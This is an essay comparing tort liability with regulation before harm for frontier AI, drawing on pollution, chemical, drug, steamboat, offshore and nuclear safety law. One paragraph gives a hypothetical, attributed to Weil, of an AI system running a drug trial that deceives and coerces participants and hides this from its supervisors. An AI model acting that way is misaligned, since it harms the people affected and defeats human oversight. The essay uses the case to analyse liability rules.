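Lawsuits are an expensive way to move money. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and the state spend a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and their own time. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so he thinks the main justification for liability has to be that it prevents accidents. (Some people would add that wrongdoers owe their victims compensation as a matter of justice.)

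On the other hand, courts incur these costs only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This favours liability when the danger rarely materialises and thousands of small businesses create it. It favours liability less for frontier models, because the regulator would have only a few companies to inspect.

The expense of suing also leaves some harms without a remedy. If a faulty program costs each of a million people $50, none of them will hire a lawyer alone, even if the developer could have fixed it for a few thousand dollars. Class actions help, but somebody has to organise them. Scherer adds that lawyers take the cases most likely to pay, which may not be the ones that would prevent the most harm. For instance, they might sue makers of driverless cars while a less visible system endangers more people.

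### Making liability reach the largest harms

Weil accepts much of this criticism. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that American tort law is not set up to handle AI catastrophes, because most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. But he thinks legislators or courts could fix this by making developers pay for near misses.

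He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. Evidence in court shows that deploying a system this untrustworthy carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million in *punitive damages* (damages beyond the victim's own loss). The developer thus pays for the risk of catastrophe while the company still exists and can afford to.

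American law is an obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the harm. The award in this example is 200 times larger. Weil replies that state courts and legislatures can change the rules. He answers the complaint that no jury could arrive at a figure like 0.2% by arguing that regulators need such estimates too, at least implicitly, and must make them without the evidence that a failure provides. That is a good reply to anyone who wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits precisely, but the threat of damages will guide developers' choices only if they can roughly predict what juries will decide.

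The more serious difficulty is that the scheme depends on near misses. Take again a release with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, or $1 billion on average. If every such release caused a small accident first, a court could charge $1 billion for that accident, and the developer with $10 billion could pay. If only one release in twenty did so, the award would have to be $20 billion to deter the developer equally, which is again more than the developer could pay. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if such warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that developers might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He would therefore base the award largely on how closely the small accidents are connected to the large ones.

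Weil's other proposal is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy its model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to insure itself. The insurer would probably be more cautious than the developer, and the developer would pay for the risk through its premium before any harm occurred. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation.

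Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else will pay. This is less likely if the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and set the premium accordingly, because the developer still saves money by being careful. Insurers can also inspect a company, insist on certain safety practices, or refuse to cover it. Trout thinks they could improve safety in this way, mostly for catastrophic risks, but doubts they will do so unprompted. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Trout would require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that its policyholders own jointly, and would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary.

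Even so, there may not be enough insurance for the worst cases. Suppose the developer in the example buys $20 billion of cover, the most that Trout thinks the market would provide. Together, the developer and its insurer stand to lose $30 billion, so removing a 1% chance of that loss is worth $300 million to them. They would pay for many precautions that the developer alone would refuse, but not for the one that costs $500 million.

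### Using liability and regulation together

In Shavell's model, the best policy usually combines regulation with lawsuits. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if there were no lawsuits, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

Combining liability with regulation is not always useful, however. If companies can pay for all the harm they might do and are certain to be sued, liability alone produces the right amount of care. If their assets or the chance of suit are low enough, the threat of liability is too weak to make anyone take more care than regulation requires, and regulation alone does just as well. Bad medical advice from a rich company's chatbot is fairly close to the first situation, because the harm is small compared with the company's assets and the victim's family may well sue. An AI-assisted biological attack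 is closer to the second. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for catastrophes, and for harm that nobody can trace, than for most injuries in the current lawsuits. Shavell similarly concluded in 1984 that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment called for direct constraints.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) present an economic model of a developer that can release an AI system to everyone, try it on a limited group first, or withhold it. Without regulation, the developer considers only the harm it suffers itself. Making it liable for all the damage corrects this completely if it can pay and agrees with society about the size of the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and releases systems that society would withhold. Charging it in advance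 for the expected harm would work only if the regulator knew how optimistic it was, and the developer could lower the charge by pretending to be pessimistic. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to decide whether a trial is necessary and how large it may be, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. This works even if the developer could not pay for the damage.

The result depends on how Guerreiro and colleagues measure success, which is by society's beliefs about the risk. If the optimistic developer were right, the same policy would keep useful systems off the market. They also assume that the regulator acts in the public interest, though they acknowledge that large companies may capture it and that harm is difficult to measure. Still, the model shows why liability might not be enough even when developers can pay for the harm they cause and courts work efficiently.

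If companies must meet a standard and can also be sued, legislators have to decide whether meeting the standard should protect them in court. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from innovations that mostly benefit other people.

Scherer's certification scheme applies this principle to AI by reserving strict liability for uncertified systems. To obtain certification, a developer would give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. The agency could certify a system for only some uses. Developers could test uncertified systems without facing strict liability as long as they followed rules designed to keep any effects inside the testing environment, such as a possible ban on networked computers.

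The scheme deals with several of the problems above. The victim of an uncertified system would not have to work out how much each company contributed to the harm, because the companies would divide the bill among themselves afterwards. If everyone responsible for a certified system were insolvent, the victim could claim from a public fund. The agency would also publish a report whenever someone won a negligence suit over a certified design, much as American investigators do after an air accident, so that other developers could learn from it.

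But the fund compensates victims without making an insolvent developer more careful, and certification is voluntary. The main attraction of certification is protection from liability, which is worth little to a developer that could not pay for the harm anyway. In the example, the developer expects to pay at most $100 million, so it would not spend $500 million to qualify unless certification won it a great many customers. Under Scherer's scheme, it could lawfully sell the dangerous model without a certificate.

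## The comparison with pollution, chemicals and drugs

Premise 3 is that societies have controlled comparable risks before harm occurred, with tolerable success. Pollution, chemicals and medicines are a good first test of this premise. They reach many people who can't inspect the source, and governments have tried several kinds of rules for them, so we can compare how well each kind worked.

### What pollution shares with AI harm

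Suppose a steel mill's soot blackens the sheets at the only laundry downwind. The laundry's owner can sue, or she can pay the mill to fit a filter if that is cheaper than moving. A million people living downwind can't strike such a bargain, because somebody would have to find them all and collect their money, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The harm is also thinly spread and often delayed, as with other public risks. Economists call costs that fall on people outside a transaction *externalities*, and the mill and its customers have little reason to consider them.

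Some harm from AI has the same features. Victims of AI-assisted hacking, for instance, took no part in the sale of the model and could not have bargained with its developer. They may suffer fraud years later without learning where the thief got their details.

The lawyers who first applied environmental law to digital policy were concerned with privacy. Hirsch (2006), in *Protecting the Inner Environment*, compared the information economy's effect on privacy with the smokestack economy's effect on the environment, and adapted environmental rules to protect privacy. In *Glass House Effect* (2013), he likened leaks of personal data to oil spills. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, argued that people who conduct mass surveillance harm everyone they watch, and should have to publish an assessment modelled on the environmental impact statement before they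 begin.

Hirsch and Froomkin were mainly concerned with harm to the people whose data is collected. Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, thought the larger harm fell on everybody else. Someone who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to the test. When political groups used Facebook's data to target false advertisements, the damage extended to everyone affected by the election result. Asking users for consent or paying them for their data does little to reduce such harm, because the user and the company produce the pollution together. Ben-Shahar points out that people are much more careful when they would suffer the harm themselves, just as they avoid buying a kerosene heater that gives off fumes indoors.

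He considered three remedies from environmental law: limits on what companies may collect, a tax on data, and liability for leaks, backed by compulsory insurance. The first two work best when regulators can measure what they are limiting or taxing. A tonne of sulphur dioxide from one chimney does roughly the same damage as a tonne from another nearby, so a tax per tonne makes sense. AI has no similar unit. Training a model that predicts the weather could take the same amount of computing power as training one that finds security flaws.

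AI also differs from pollution in that its harm can come from the same abilities that make it useful. Soot is an unwanted by-product, and a steel mill can filter it out and still make the same steel. But the ability to find flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people who repair those flaws, so a developer can't always remove the danger without making the product less useful.

Scholz (2020) argued in *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* that the popular comparison of data with oil fails both as logic and as a legal analogy. One difference is that people can copy data without limit, whereas burning oil uses it up. Ben-Shahar himself accepts that cleaning up leaked data is largely impossible. The same is true of an open-weight model after release. This makes the analogy less useful as a guide to cleaning up but strengthens the case for acting early.

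Pollution control has clearly reduced some harms. In government surveys from the late 1970s, American children aged one to five had an average of about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made refiners phase lead out of petrol, and by the 2010s the average was below 1. American health officials now follow up any child at 3.5 or above. The EPA also estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020. That estimate comes from a model, and the agency was judging its own programme, so the blood tests are stronger evidence.

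However, companies had been selling leaded petrol since 1923, so the rules came after half a century of harm and prevented more of it. This example is weaker support for regulating AI before a first catastrophe. Laws on chemicals and drugs are a closer comparison, because some of them apply to products that have not yet hurt anyone.

### Who has to prove what

Even a law that applies before sale may protect people poorly if the regulator has to prove that a product is dangerous. The table compares the burden of proof under several laws and what each law meant for an untested product.

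| Law | Who had to show what | Could an untested product go on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| US Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | The government: that a product was adulterated or falsely labelled | Yes |
| US drug law from 1938 | The maker: that a new drug was safe | No |
| US drug law from 1962 | The maker: that a new drug was safe and worked | No |
| US food additives law, 1958 | The maker: that an additive was safe | No, unless experts generally recognised it as safe |
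| US Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | The EPA: that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| The same Act after 2016 | The EPA: as before, but it must also rule on each new chemical | Only after the EPA's ruling, if the chemical was new |
| EU REACH regulation, 2006 | The maker or importer: how people could use the chemical safely | Not at one tonne a year or more |

The Toxic Substances Control Act left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but generally didn't have to test it first. The EPA could order tests, but usually only if it already had evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed, and often only the tests could have provided that evidence.

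The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy the regulator's burden was under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Doctors had known for decades that asbestos fibres cause fatal lung disease, and in 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule banning almost all products containing it. A federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Act required the "least burdensome" remedy that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the EPA had chosen a ban without properly ruling out milder measures. The judges also remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as some of the banned products, and they objected to the cost, which the EPA put at $450 million to $800 million to save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years.

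The EPA had restricted only a handful of existing chemicals under the Act by 2016, when Congress rewrote it. The new version dropped the least-burdensome test, required the agency to decide whether a chemical was dangerous before considering costs, and made it easier to order chemical testing. In 2024, the EPA banned the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt. If the EPA could fail to prove its case against asbestos under the original Act, an agency with the same burden would have little hope of stopping an AI model that had not yet injured anybody.

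REACH requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year and to supply data on its hazards, under the slogan "no data, no market". The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people a chemical will reach, though it has little to do with how poisonous the chemical is. Compute thresholds for AI rely on a similar proxy. The regulation has produced data on more than 20,000 substances. But companies write their own registrations, and when German government scientists checked some of them, they found that many lacked required information.

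A stricter approach is to ban a hazard outright, as the Delaney Clause of the 1958 food additives law did for additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, then dropped the label in 2000, after research showed that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people. In January 2025, the FDA used the clause to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, even though the agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a process that doesn't occur in humans.

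A zero-tolerance rule for a chemical saves officials from arguing about how much risk is acceptable, but the size of the risk has no effect on their decision. The rule also becomes stricter as chemists learn to detect smaller traces. A ban on any AI model that could give the slightest help with a weapon would have the same defect, because better testers would find some help in more models, even if the models were no more dangerous.

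There is less evidence that these chemical laws reduced disease than that removing lead from petrol did. Cancers can take decades to appear and have many causes, and the EPA restricted so few chemicals under the 1976 Act that there is little effect to look for. REACH has clearly made companies produce information, but its effect on health is much harder to measure.

### How American drug law came to require proof

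The history of medicines gives better evidence, because the law became stricter in stages. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes the weaknesses of the 1906 Act, which mainly required honest labels and usually let officials act only once a product was on the market. In 1911, the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about what was in a medicine but not false claims that it cured disease. In 1914, the Court ruled that the government could condemn food containing an added poison only by showing that the poison might make the food harmful.

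The Meat Inspection Act, which Congress passed the same year, took a very different approach by putting federal inspectors inside packing plants to prevent contamination at each stage. The largest meatpackers had opposed inspection, but they came to support it after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* frightened their customers, and they got taxpayers to pay for it. So in 1906 Congress already knew how to regulate a product before sale, but it didn't do so for most drugs.

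The United States began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe only after a mass poisoning. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its Elixir Sulfanilamide, but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA had to seize the product on the ground that its name was misleading, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed them to sell it if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

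The next disaster was thalidomide, which doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea. The 1938 law had already protected the United States from most of the harm before Congress passed the 1962 amendments, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* credits with ensuring that nothing similar would happen again. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety until doctors abroad discovered the birth defects. Thousands of affected babies were born in West Germany, compared with 17 known cases in the United States.

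This is some of the best evidence that control before sale can work, because the same drug was subject to different rules at about the same time. But it is only one example, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the drug through. American law also let the company give the tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, which led to some of the American cases.

The 1962 amendments closed much of this gap by giving the FDA more control over trials in humans and generally requiring the patients' consent. Congress thus extended regulation from the sale of drugs to their development, a step many people now want for AI. A company also had to show through well-controlled studies that its drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, and found more than 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective. The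 requirement therefore kept many useless medicines from patients, though this benefit has to be weighed against the harm from delaying good ones.

### An FDA for AI

*Boiler Wrecks* compares the 1906 Act with S.B. 1047, a bill on frontier models that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their models before release, but it would not have required an official to agree that a model was safe. Others want AI companies to face the same burden as drug companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* objects that such proposals would lead to technological stagnation.

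Tutt (2017), a US government lawyer, made the most detailed early proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms*. He argued that drugs and machine-learning systems are unpredictable in similar ways. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction, and the hair-loss treatment Rogaine began as a medicine for high blood pressure. His proposed agency would sort algorithms by how easily people could predict and explain their behaviour, and would leave most of them alone. The riskiest would need approval for an intended use. For example, the agency might approve a self-driving system only for motorways, and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere.

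In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what makes drug approval possible. They define "approval regulation" as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. The two parts strengthen each other, because a company that wants approval has to run the tests the regulator asks for. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has reason to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers that depend on frequent releases would have a similar incentive.

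Staged trials could carry over to AI fairly well. A drug company usually tests a new drug for toxicity in a few healthy people, then tests it in larger groups of patients. A developer could give a model to a small group of users and expand access as the results came in, much as Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug generally sits on a shelf and harms nobody, while someone could steal and use an AI model that its developer had decided not to release. Trials would therefore need good security, and might begin too late to deal with every danger.

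Regulators could also monitor AI after it is sold, as they do with drugs. Doctors and companies report side effects to the FDA, which can change a drug's label or remove the drug from the market. Monitoring would be easier with AI in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of its use and correct it for every customer at once. The company could do neither for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* recommends requiring developers of medical algorithms to disclose information about how their products work, so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them in use and supplement the FDA's review.

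But monitoring cannot replace approval, because companies are more cooperative when they still need permission. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%.

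Three other features of drug approval fit frontier models badly. The first is a defined use. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they have medical training and can lose their licences. People may ask a general-purpose model for a recipe or for help breaking into a bank's computers, usually with no professional in between. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits particular applications best. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the underlying models.

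Drug approval also relies on a stable product. Every tablet contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model, however, can be altered by developers and customers, who may train it further or connect it to new software. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can affect its risks, which makes it hard to tell whether old test results still apply or when the model has become a new product that needs fresh approval.

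The hardest thing to transfer is a measurable *endpoint*, the outcome that a trial counts, such as deaths or cases of liver damage. Some AI systems have one. Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car is fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. If a car's true rate were exactly 1.13, and accidents occurred independently, the chance of its driving *n* hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be

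*e*^(−1.13*n*).

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 2.65, so even a car with a perfect record would need to drive about 265 million miles to meet the standard. That would take a large fleet, but the company would know what to count.

Nobody can run the equivalent of a drug trial for a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell compare the problem to a flaw in the tests that American regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug reviewers can miss dangers too, but they know from long experience to check the liver and the heart.

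Medicine has a partial answer to this problem. When deaths would take too long to count, the FDA often accepts a *surrogate endpoint*, such as whether a tumour shrinks. Capability evaluations play a similar role for AI. They measure whether a model could help with an attack, so regulators don't have to wait for one. But surrogates can mislead. Doctors used to give heart patients certain drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to prevent sudden death. A 1989 trial of two of these drugs found that patients taking either one died more often than those taking a placebo. Researchers discovered the mistake by counting deaths, which would be too late in an AI catastrophe.

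Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models like drugs may not exist yet, but they don't think the obstacles are permanent. The FDA could not have run its current system in 1906 either, because the necessary pharmacology and statistics developed later. Regulation can also encourage companies to develop such knowledge. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to investigate them to get approval. Companies that needed approval for AI models might likewise learn to test them better.

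American drug law is a difficult model for regulating AI before harm occurs, because it improved largely in response to disasters. In a 2016 essay, Tutt observes that the United States expanded the FDA's powers after several tragedies, and warns against waiting for similar tragedies with AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor strategy if the worst harms would be hard to recover from. The country could recover from the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings and write a better law the next year, but that may not be possible after a much larger AI disaster.

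## The comparison with steam boilers, chemical plants and nuclear reactors

A steel mill's smoke harms its neighbours a little every day, but a boiler can run well for years and then kill a hundred people in a second. Some of the AI harms that worry people most would also be sudden. Governments have regulated machines that fail in this way since the 1830s, and the results of that regulation complete the test of premise 3.

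### Three laws on steamboats

On April 25, 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* had just left the Cincinnati waterfront when all four boilers exploded. About 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers died or disappeared. The US Congress passed its first Steamboat Act that July. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that the Act required owners to get a licence from an inspector, but did not define a safe boiler or specify how many lifeboats were "suitable".

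Local federal judges, who were not experts themselves, chose the inspectors. The Act barred anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats, which excluded many of the people who understood them. The judges appointed some inspectors of doubtful ability, and each inspector decided for himself what counted as safe. An AI regulator could face a similar shortage of independent experts, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

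Ignorance about boilers was only part of the problem. By 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had published findings on why boilers burst, based on several years of federally funded experiments, but the 1838 Act reflected little of this research.

In July 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River while racing a rival boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed a second, much more detailed Act. Boilermakers could use only certain materials. Inspectors had to test each boiler by pumping it full of water at high pressure, which makes a weak boiler leak or crack but not explode. They also had to examine and license pilots and engineers for the first time.

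The worst disaster happened under the improved law, the 1852 Act. On April 27, 1865, the *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, when a boiler explosion destroyed it near Memphis. An estimated 1,700 people died. The crew had pressed a boilermaker to patch a damaged boiler, though he wanted to make larger repairs, and officials had ignored warnings about the crowding. The patched boiler violated the Act, but Congress had left enforcement to scattered local officials.

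The third Act, in 1871, put a national Steamboat Inspection Service in charge. Its inspectors had to meet the same qualifications everywhere. They licensed captains and mates as well as pilots and engineers, investigated accidents, and could limit the number of passengers. The service could write safety rules itself, so Congress didn't have to pass a new law whenever boilers changed. The US Coast Guard does this work today.

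Two changes seem to have mattered most. The 1852 Act gave inspectors a definite test to apply, and the 1871 Act made someone accountable for whether they applied it. Congress also gradually extended the rules beyond boilers to their operators and to passenger numbers.

*Boiler Wrecks* draws similar lessons for AI, and criticizes S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, for leaving technical details to a state agency and board. That criticism seems misplaced, since the trouble in 1838 was that nobody settled the technical details at all, and the 1871 Act also left many of them to an agency.

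The steamboat story is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on famous disasters and lacks accident rates. *Boiler Wrecks* holds that steamboat safety needed no further massive reform after 1871. But even a national service with clear rules could still fail if its inspectors didn't look closely. In 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about 1,000 people, only weeks after an inspector had passed it. Its life jackets were rotten and its fire hoses burst.

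### Making the operator show that the plant is safe

A steamboat inspector could work through a list of parts. This is harder at a large chemical works or on an oil platform, where no two plants are quite alike and the operator's engineers know far more than a visiting inspector. British regulators came to rely instead on *safety cases*, in which the operator makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

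For example, an operator might claim that the crew of an oil platform could survive a gas fire. The operator then divides this into smaller claims: the detectors would pick up a leak, valves would shut off the gas, and the living quarters would keep out smoke until help came. Test records and calculations support each one. The operator also looks for "defeaters", or conditions in which the argument would fail, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains. The claim about the valves fails, for instance, if someone has removed one for repair.

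Two accidents did much to spread this method beyond the nuclear industry. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant at Flixborough in eastern England removed a cracked reactor vessel and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody properly calculated whether the pipe could bear the load. It gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. British officials then began to plan special rules for the most dangerous plants. A toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive on such plants. From the mid-1980s, their operators in Britain had to send the authorities a written report on their major hazards and how they controlled them.

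In 1988, the night crew of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and caught fire, and 167 men died. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. On his recommendation, regulations introduced in 1992 required every offshore operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, which had to accept it before the installation could operate.

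This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the operator, as American drug law does, but gives the operator more freedom to choose how to make the plant safe. Its weakness is that the people who write a safety case know the conclusion before they begin. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticism Touzet and colleagues summarise, warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest, so she would have them try to show that it is unsafe.

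The loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, supports her warning. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. An official review found that the people preparing the case had missed serious dangers and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their own policies on frontier models. But an offshore operator has to satisfy HSE, whereas a company that writes a safety case under its own policy is judging itself. AI developers also often have to test a substitute for the claim they care about, much like the surrogate endpoints in drug trials. An engineer on an offshore platform can usually test the valve itself, but a developer who wants to show that a model cannot help a criminal break into a power company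 might only be able to show that it failed a set of 40 hacking exercises.

### Licensing a reactor

Nuclear regulators ask for a safety case and extensive calculations. The procedure varies between countries, but the main steps are similar.

A company submits its reactor design before building, and inspectors compare it with published safety principles. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) describes how this worked in Britain when HSE was the licensing authority. The inspectors examined the company's management and operating procedures as closely as its engineering. The operator also had to rehearse its emergency plans with bodies such as the police, hospitals and fire services.

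The design then has to pass *deterministic* tests. The company must show that the reactor would survive each of a limited list of severe but credible accidents, called design basis accidents, under pessimistic assumptions. For example, if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency cooling must keep the fuel below a fixed temperature, even if the worst single failure in the safety systems happens at the same time. Each test is pass or fail, and the calculation doesn't include how likely the accident is.

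*Probabilistic* assessment also estimates likelihoods. Analysts start with a possible fault, trace the sequences of events that could follow, and combine the probabilities along each sequence. They work at three levels: how often the core would be damaged, how likely radioactive material would then be to escape from the building, and how a release would affect people and the environment outside.

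Much of the value of this work comes from finding weaknesses that several safeguards share. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool it, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if both pumps depend on one power supply that has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 500, twenty times higher.

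The first large study of this kind appeared in the United States in 1975, and regulators took much more interest after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years later. A valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling until part of the core melted. Touzet and colleagues explain that such a mixture of equipment failures and human errors had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis, while the newer methods suited it well. Designers also learned from the accident, and according to HSE, the automatic systems in modern reactors need no help for the first half hour after a shutdown, so operators don't have to rush decisions.

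Neither method protects against a bad assumption. The designers of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had allowed for a much lower tsunami than the one that struck in 2011. That one wave flooded most of the backup generators, which were there in case other equipment failed, and three reactors melted down.

### One in a million and one in a billion

A regulator who has calculated a probability still has to decide how much risk is too much. HSE started from the riskiest work that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, which killed about 1 in 1,000 of them a year. People living near a plant have not chosen the danger, so HSE set their limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large plant, roughly the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident. Below 1 in a million a year, about the chance of electrocution at home, HSE thought it unreasonable to demand further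 improvements that cost money.

Between those two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended this scheme beyond nuclear power. For chemical plants, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains what the operator must do at each level. If the risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle range, the operator must make an argument specific to its plant, and the argument must be fuller when the risk is greater. In the lowest range, following up-to-date good practice may be enough.

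Aviation's well-known figure of one in a billion applies to each *catastrophic failure condition* of an airliner, such as a total loss of control that would normally destroy the aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the average probability of each such condition should be about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

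The figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in the design of an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. Adding up every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

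10^−6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^−9 per flight hour.

| Target | Probability | Period | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that the UK public should tolerate | 1 in 10,000 | Per year | One person's death because of one large industrial plant |
| Benchmark for new UK nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | Per year | One person's death because of the station |
| Broadly acceptable in the UK | 1 in 1 million | Per year | One person's death from a particular cause |
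| US airliner systems | About 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour | Each catastrophic failure condition |

How strict a limit is depends on its units. If an airliner had 100 catastrophic failure conditions and each exactly met the limit, its systems would cause one catastrophe in every 10 million flight hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 such airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one about every three years. (FAA guidance states that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.) Similarly, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a chatbot one catastrophe a day if people held a billion conversations with it every day.

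A limit on each person's risk can also be met when there is a chance of a disaster. Imagine an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1% of the British population, or nearly 700,000 people. The risk to any one person would be only 1 in 100,000 a year, which is HSE's benchmark for a new nuclear station. HSE therefore separately considered *societal risk*, the risk of large accidents to society as a whole. It inferred from the standards used for the Thames flood barrier and the industrial plants at Canvey Island that people might tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year. It added that they could reasonably demand a lower risk where they had a choice, as with nuclear power. But its examples were accidents with about a thousand casualties, so they offer little guidance on a catastrophe hundreds of times larger.

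Aviation also shows how much can depend on one judgement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor on each aircraft. Boeing had not classed such a malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds, so the rule against single failures did not apply. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failures and the time pilots take to respond, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

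*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that there is no record of a commercial plane crash caused by a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this only because the software met its specification, and the specification was wrong. No frontier model has a specification nearly complete enough for an inspector to check its behaviour against.

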